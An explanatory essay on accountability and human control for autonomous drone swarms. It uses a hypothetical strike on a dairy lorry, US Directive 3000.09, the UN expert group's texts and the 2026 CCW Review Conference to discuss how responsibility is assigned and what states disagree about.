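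The problem is more serious when some of the votes are missing. Attack drones often destroy themselves, along with any records they have not sent. Suppose a group is meant to attack only if at least four of its six drones agree. After an attack, investigators recover two logs, both recording a vote of "not a target". If the rule worked, the other four drones must all have voted "target". But the logs would also fit a fault that let the group attack with only three votes.

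Mako warns in Small Wars Journal that drones operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. He thinks this would make alleged violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Drones could reduce the problem by storing copies of one another's records, though this would use some of the group's radio capacity and would not help if all six were lost.

Investigators may also miss problems that several incidents have in common because, according to critics cited by Bo and colleagues, armed forces tend to treat each harmful incident separately. If the same software misidentifies the same kind of lorry in five valleys, five separate inquiries could each conclude that the incident was an accident. Investigators who compared the logs would be more likely to discover that someone had known about the fault after the second incident.

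### Six drones and a lorry

Suppose a commander orders six drones to attack military lorries on a valley road before 16:00. At 15:20 all six strike a dairy lorry and kill its driver. A company had trained the recognition software, an officer at headquarters had chosen the composition rule and its settings, and the commander had chosen the road, the deadline and the type of target.

If each drone had to meet its own threshold, the logs might record that all six were between 81 and 88 per cent confident and the threshold was 80. Suppose the headquarters officer had lowered it from 90 the previous month because the drones were missing too many real targets. At 90, none would have attacked, so the attack depended on the officer's decision. An investigator would want to know whether the officer had seen figures for wrong identifications and whether anyone had told the commander about the change.

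If people also confirmed each attack, there would be up to six confirmations to examine. A confirmation does not show how carefully anyone looked. Mako cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent an average of 20 seconds approving each target that AI had proposed. The investigator would have to find out what each operator saw and how much time they had.

If the operation counted as a success when at least four of the six drones reached their targets, this one was a complete success. That rule does not explain why the drones treated the dairy lorry as a target, so the investigator would have to find a separate decision about identification. But whoever wrote the rule measured success without counting wrong targets as failures. If the planners expected two drones to go astray, the investigator could also fairly ask where they expected those drones to go.

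If the drones followed a leader, the leader's log would contain the identification and the other five would show only that the followers received it. The investigator could concentrate on whoever set the leader's parameters and whoever decided that the followers did not need to check the identification. Oktenli thinks the main question in such cases is whether the person who set the parameters understood what the followers would do. If the commander had approved the lorry as a target from the leader's camera picture, the commander would be the obvious person to question first.

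Under all three rules, people made decisions that contributed to the driver's death, but quite possibly none of them committed a war crime. Nobody wanted to attack a civilian. If the headquarters officer had ignored clear warnings about the lower threshold, a prosecutor might be able to prove recklessness, but recklessness would probably be enough only under the Protocol. Command responsibility would not apply without a subordinate's crime. The state might be responsible, depending on whether the attack was a breach or an accident, and it could compensate the family without admitting a legal duty to do so.

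### When the picture was false

Suppose instead that the enemy had spent three weeks corrupting the drones' shared picture to show military lorries using the dairy's route every afternoon. If the drones used this picture when identifying vehicles, all six could exceed their thresholds, however high the officer had set them. The group that needed only enough arrivals would again record a success, and the leader would pass its mistake to the followers. The logs could look orderly in all three cases.

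The deception might clear the commander. Some experts think the law should judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. If every available source showed military lorries, the attack may have been a reasonable mistake. But if the commander's staff had a photograph showing only dairy lorries, taken that morning by an aircraft outside the network, the investigator would ask why nobody had compared it with the network's information.

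If nobody was assigned to compare them, the failure would lie largely with whoever organised the unit, and the case against the state would be stronger than the case against any individual. The enemy might share the blame, especially if it meant to draw the attack onto the dairy lorry, but the attacker would still have a duty to verify its target.

A state could also falsely claim that its drones had been deceived, since deception is a convenient explanation for almost any mistake. To test the claim, an investigator would need evidence from outside the drones' shared picture of the battlefield.

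### Remedies

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Oktenli wants these reviews to cover the composition rule and to establish where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation.

This change would be useful because a reviewer learns little about the group from testing one drone. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and find no agreed answer. For a swarm, it is also unclear which error rate to use, because the group's rate can differ greatly from a single drone's, depending on how many drones must agree.

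A good review would show an investigator of the attack on the dairy lorry what the state knew about the weapon and which uses it had approved. If the reviewers had approved a threshold of 90 and headquarters had used 80 without asking them, that would be valuable evidence about what the headquarters officer knew. The review could not show what happened on the road, and it might be out of date if users had written new tactics since, because states have not agreed which software changes require a new review. The investigator might not see the review, since states do not have to publish the results. Countries outside the Protocol, including the United States, are not bound by Article 36, though they may review weapons under their own rules.

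Tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them, could establish more of the facts. Oktenli says a good log can show whether the drones' sensors agreed, how confident the system was, when each step happened, and whether the system changed its assessment before the final one. In the lorry case, such a log would show at once that all six drones had barely passed the threshold. The British government has argued that the recording systems an autonomous weapon needs might even improve accountability.

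But a log cannot show whether the drones' information about the world was correct, or what the commander understood when giving the order. With some machine learning software, it may show the inputs and outputs but not why the software produced those outputs. Even a log that nobody can alter secretly can be destroyed with the drone or withheld by a government. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators usually depend on states' willingness to share such information.

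Oktenli therefore also wants checks on the data that the group relies on. The staff could regularly compare the shared picture with a source that does not feed into it, or see whether it shows a friendly vehicle where they already know it is. An investigator could use the results to judge whether the picture was reliable shortly before the attack, and whether anyone ignored a warning. A picture that passed a check could still be wrong about the dairy lorry, because the enemy might have deceived both sources or falsified only the part that nobody checked.

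The simplest remedy is to name a commander for each mission. This fits the April 2026 summary by the chair of the UN's expert group, which, as quoted by JURIST, calls on states to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command. An investigator would know whom to question first, and the commander would have a strong reason to ask awkward questions before launch, such as whether anyone had changed the threshold.

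But naming someone does not give that person knowledge or control. If headquarters could lower the threshold without telling the commander, the commander's name on the order would mostly help headquarters avoid blame. The commander would need to see the current settings and have the right to refuse the mission. Recording who made the other important decisions would also help. The British government has said there should be an auditable trail of the people who decide to field a weapon and of their assessments of whether it suits a particular operation. For the dairy lorry, that trail should show which officer lowered the threshold, why, and what figures the officer had at the time.

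## What states require of human control

States broadly agree that a person must remain responsible when a swarm attacks, but they disagree about how much that person must know beforehand and be able to change after launch.

Suppose a commander sends thirty drones, each with one weapon, into a valley and approves attacks on any missile launcher there before 16:00. Nobody will look at the individual launchers before the drones attack them. The two main standards for human involvement treat this order more similarly than the diplomatic arguments about them suggest.

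### Judgment and control

The United States requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but deliberately sets no fixed level. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) explains that the appropriate level varies with the system and the mission, and even between functions of the same weapon. A defence against incoming drones may need less human input during an engagement than an attack drone over a city.

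Many other states want "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group in Geneva (the GGE on LAWS), says this is needed for the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons to comply with international law. It lists measures states should take, such as limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

Campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, told the expert group in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon.

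The best argument for the American standard is that no single threshold would suit every weapon. Requiring a person to approve every shot might be sensible for a drone over a village but disastrous for a ship with twenty missiles approaching. American officials add that the law already requires human judgment where it matters most, in distinguishing civilians, weighing harm and taking precautions. They also argue that a stricter rule would favour opponents who ignored it.

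The best argument for requiring control is that a person can judge well and then be unable to act on new information. A commander might be right to launch the thirty drones at 14:00 but unable to call off the attack when a bus stops beside a launcher at 14:20. A requirement for "appropriate" judgment is also hard to violate, because an official who wants to field a weapon can describe whatever judgment it allows as appropriate. Mako and Al-Thani see real advantages in the American approach but warn that without stronger safeguards it could become "more formal than substantive".

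Under the American standard, the commander has exercised judgment about where, when and against what to use force. Whether that judgment is enough depends on what the commander knows about the valley and the software. The order looks appropriate if the valley is empty and the drones rarely mistake other objects for launchers. If the valley contains a village, two conscientious officers could disagree about whether the order is appropriate, and the wording of the standard would not settle the question.

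The Geneva draft gives the commander more specific guidance. It names four limits, and the order sets all of them except the number of attacks, so the drones could make thirty. If each attack had an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object, the chance that at least one of the thirty would do so would be about 45 per cent. With a limit of five attacks, it would be about 10 per cent.

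But "context-appropriate" is nearly as flexible as "appropriate", and the draft says only that states "should" take these measures. It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, Vol. 13, No. 3, records that in 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If indirect control is enough, the commander's order may count as control.

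The order fails if "meaningful human control" requires a person to judge each target, but it could pass while the link works if supervision and the ability to stop the drones are enough. In a joint statement quoted by JURIST, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross call for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation", which is closer to the second interpretation.

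### Directive 3000.09

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy whose 2012 edition contained the clause on lost communications. The directive covers the development, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive a review when there is an urgent military need.

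Some weapons do not need this senior review, though the rest of the directive still applies to them. They include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, certain systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

The thirty drones would need the review because their software chooses the launchers. If the software worked only when the commander selected every launcher individually, the drones would be exempt. A swarm that could operate either way would still need the review.

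Even after a weapon passes the review, commanders and operators must use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. For the thirty drones, engineers therefore have to build in and test the 16:00 deadline.

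The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though it is often mistaken for a ban. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Horowitz said the revision was not a major change of policy, although it added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process.

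The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 edition. It was still the latest edition in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No reliable public report shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 edition appears to remain in force.

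According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. One chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may be current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it. The official did not define a critical decision, so it is unclear whether the commander's single order to the thirty drones would meet that standard.

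### Whether a swarm changes its own mission

The Geneva draft goes further than the American directive in trying to stop a weapon from changing its own task. According to JURIST, the April 2026 version from the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called on states to ensure three things that bear directly on swarms: that a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, that people can adequately anticipate and control its effects, and that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters.

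The December 2025 version explains that the required chain of command includes a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's choices. A named commander who leaves that assessment to the drones would therefore not meet the requirement.

To anticipate the effects, the commander of the thirty drones would need to know how often the group picks the wrong object, not just how often one drone does, and how that rate changes as the group loses drones.

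The rule on mission parameters applies to changes "without human intervention", including those made through machine learning during the mission. The December draft does not define the parameters, but they are most likely the four limits it lists elsewhere: target types, duration, area and number of attacks.

On that reading, reassigning a task complies with the rule, because none of the four limits changes when one drone takes over a launcher assigned to another. A commander who wants to keep the drones away from the village would have to make the route a parameter too.

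Recruitment is harder to assess. DARPA wanted CODE's aircraft to recruit others from nearby friendly forces. If the thirty drones recruit ten more, each with one weapon, the group can make forty attacks instead of thirty. A set limit of thirty attacks for the whole group would still apply, but if the commander relied on the number of drones to limit the attacks, the software has raised that limit by a third.

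Another commander agreed to lend the ten drones, which could count as human intervention in the recruitment, but only if that commander knew the group would use them to attack.

A defender could also say that ten extra drones are not a *significant* change. The word "significantly" is useful in the draft, since without it a drone might need permission to alter its route by a metre. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as significant, and express it in numbers, before software can apply the rule.

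### Whether the weapon is the group or the drone

None of these official texts explicitly describes a swarm as a single weapon. The December draft comes closest, because its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can choose and attack a target without operator intervention. Thirty drones that share information and divide up targets fit that description well, although the draft does not mention swarms.

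A swarm can split the work so that no drone seems autonomous on its own. Suppose one drone finds and selects launchers but carries no weapon, while another attacks whatever the first selects. If a reviewer examined them separately, neither would clearly be an autonomous weapon, but together they select and attack targets without a person.

CSIS makes a related argument about American policy. It says officials still apply the directive's definition mainly to the drone or missile, and proposes extending it to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The think tank also wants the United States to develop such software faster. Its proposal shows that the directive's treatment of a swarm is open to argument, which the wording of the forthcoming update could help to settle.

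Reviewers who assessed the group as one weapon would still need to examine each drone. A drone that leaves the group may have different sensors from the rest, and a group that ten more drones have joined is no longer quite the combination that the reviewers approved.

The expert group's chair also said on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, that approving a category of target does not take a weapon outside the definition if the system chooses the objects within that category. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets" that people determine themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. He said the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its purpose.

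On that reading, the thirty drones are an autonomous weapon even though the commander chose launchers as the targets and set the valley and the deadline. For the Geneva text, the chair's explanation also rules out the broad reading of "specific group" that a lawyer might argue for under the Pentagon's 2012 clause, but it does not bind the Pentagon.

### The September text

The expert group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. This was an achievement for a group that included Russia, China and the United States, but states accepted weaker wording to reach it. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

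Brazil said the group had dropped references to reliability, predictability and traceability. It also regretted that the text did not recognise the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The chair said the text still included a requirement to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. A commander could meet that weaker requirement by understanding that the effects would be hard to limit.

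France listed limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters among the missing elements. Hours before the text was adopted, Türkiye had said that paragraph 36D did not prevent autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised. The group may have weakened or removed the clause that evening, or the paragraph may have mentioned parameters without forbidding the system to change them. Either way, it would be a mistake to quote the April wording as agreed by states.

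The phrase about control also changed. In March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Mako and Al-Thani. In September its delegation praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment". Brazil and Türkiye used the same word order, in which "human" describes the judgment but not necessarily the control. The United States may have found this wording easier to accept, though its delegation did not say so in its statement.

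Italy's delegate said that people could exercise this judgment and control directly or indirectly. Türkiye added that the references to control did not require constant direct control at every phase. Both interpretations would allow a commander to approve an area, a target type and a deadline, and then let thirty drones operate within those limits.

### The Review Conference

The September text went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have.

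Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop". The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, did not name those delegations.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The decision's wording does allow the experts to recommend one, but they could equally recommend a political declaration that no state would be legally obliged to follow. Until they finish, the decision adds no restrictions to existing law.

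News organisations differ on who was to blame for this outcome. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) relays a more cautious AP account, in which advocates blamed major powers, including Russia and the United States, for resisting stronger language. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, cites the Guardian as reporting that Russia obstructed and prolonged the talks, while the United States did not support binding rules.

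These accounts are compatible. The conference decides by consensus, so any one of several opposing states can block a proposal, and a state can oppose one without delaying the talks. The accounts support the claim that Russia and the United States opposed a binding mandate. There is less evidence that Russia deliberately slowed the meeting, and only Reuters names Israel as an opponent.

The number of supporters also depends on what counts as support. In August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Reuters reported that about 100 favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross. A state could vote for the resolution without wanting the instrument to be binding.

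### What the governments and campaigners want

Russia's September statement was the clearest rejection of new rules. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies, he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and these weapons could reduce harm. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form. Under that approach, Russia could treat the order to the thirty drones as sufficient control, and no other state could point to an agreed rule against it.

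The American statement was less categorical. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies and on when states should review a modified weapon. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting time, and for states to voluntarily share information about their practice. The question of when to review a modified weapon matters for swarms because adding a drone or a new tactic could change how the group chooses targets without changing any individual drone.

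China said it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to all, but it did not commit to a binding treaty. None of the accounts of the November conference listed China among the opponents.

Less is public about Israel and Ukraine. LB.ua places Ukraine among the states that supported or could accept a new protocol, although Ukraine is using increasingly autonomous drones in a war. Khaama Press's summary of the Reuters report gives no reasons for Israel's opposition.

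The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty with limits that the Geneva text lacks. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, and not civilian objects that become military targets because of how they are used.

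The order to attack missile launchers would probably satisfy both limits, even though a launcher may have a crew. An order to attack any vehicle carrying ammunition would not, because many of them could be ordinary lorries. The Red Cross would still want the drones' behaviour to be predictable, so limiting the targets to launchers would not be enough if the drones often mistook tractors for them.

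Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit systems that target people and systems that humans cannot meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). It called the November decision a "watered-down mandate" and warned that delay would put civilians at risk.

Supporters of a treaty also have to decide whether it would be worth having without the states that build most of these weapons. Singapore argued in September that such a treaty would hardly be effective. Austria, responding to general calls for more discussion, said that another deliberative mandate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Singapore is right that a treaty does not bind states outside it, but requiring every major military power to agree first would let those with the least interest in limits delay the treaty for everyone else.
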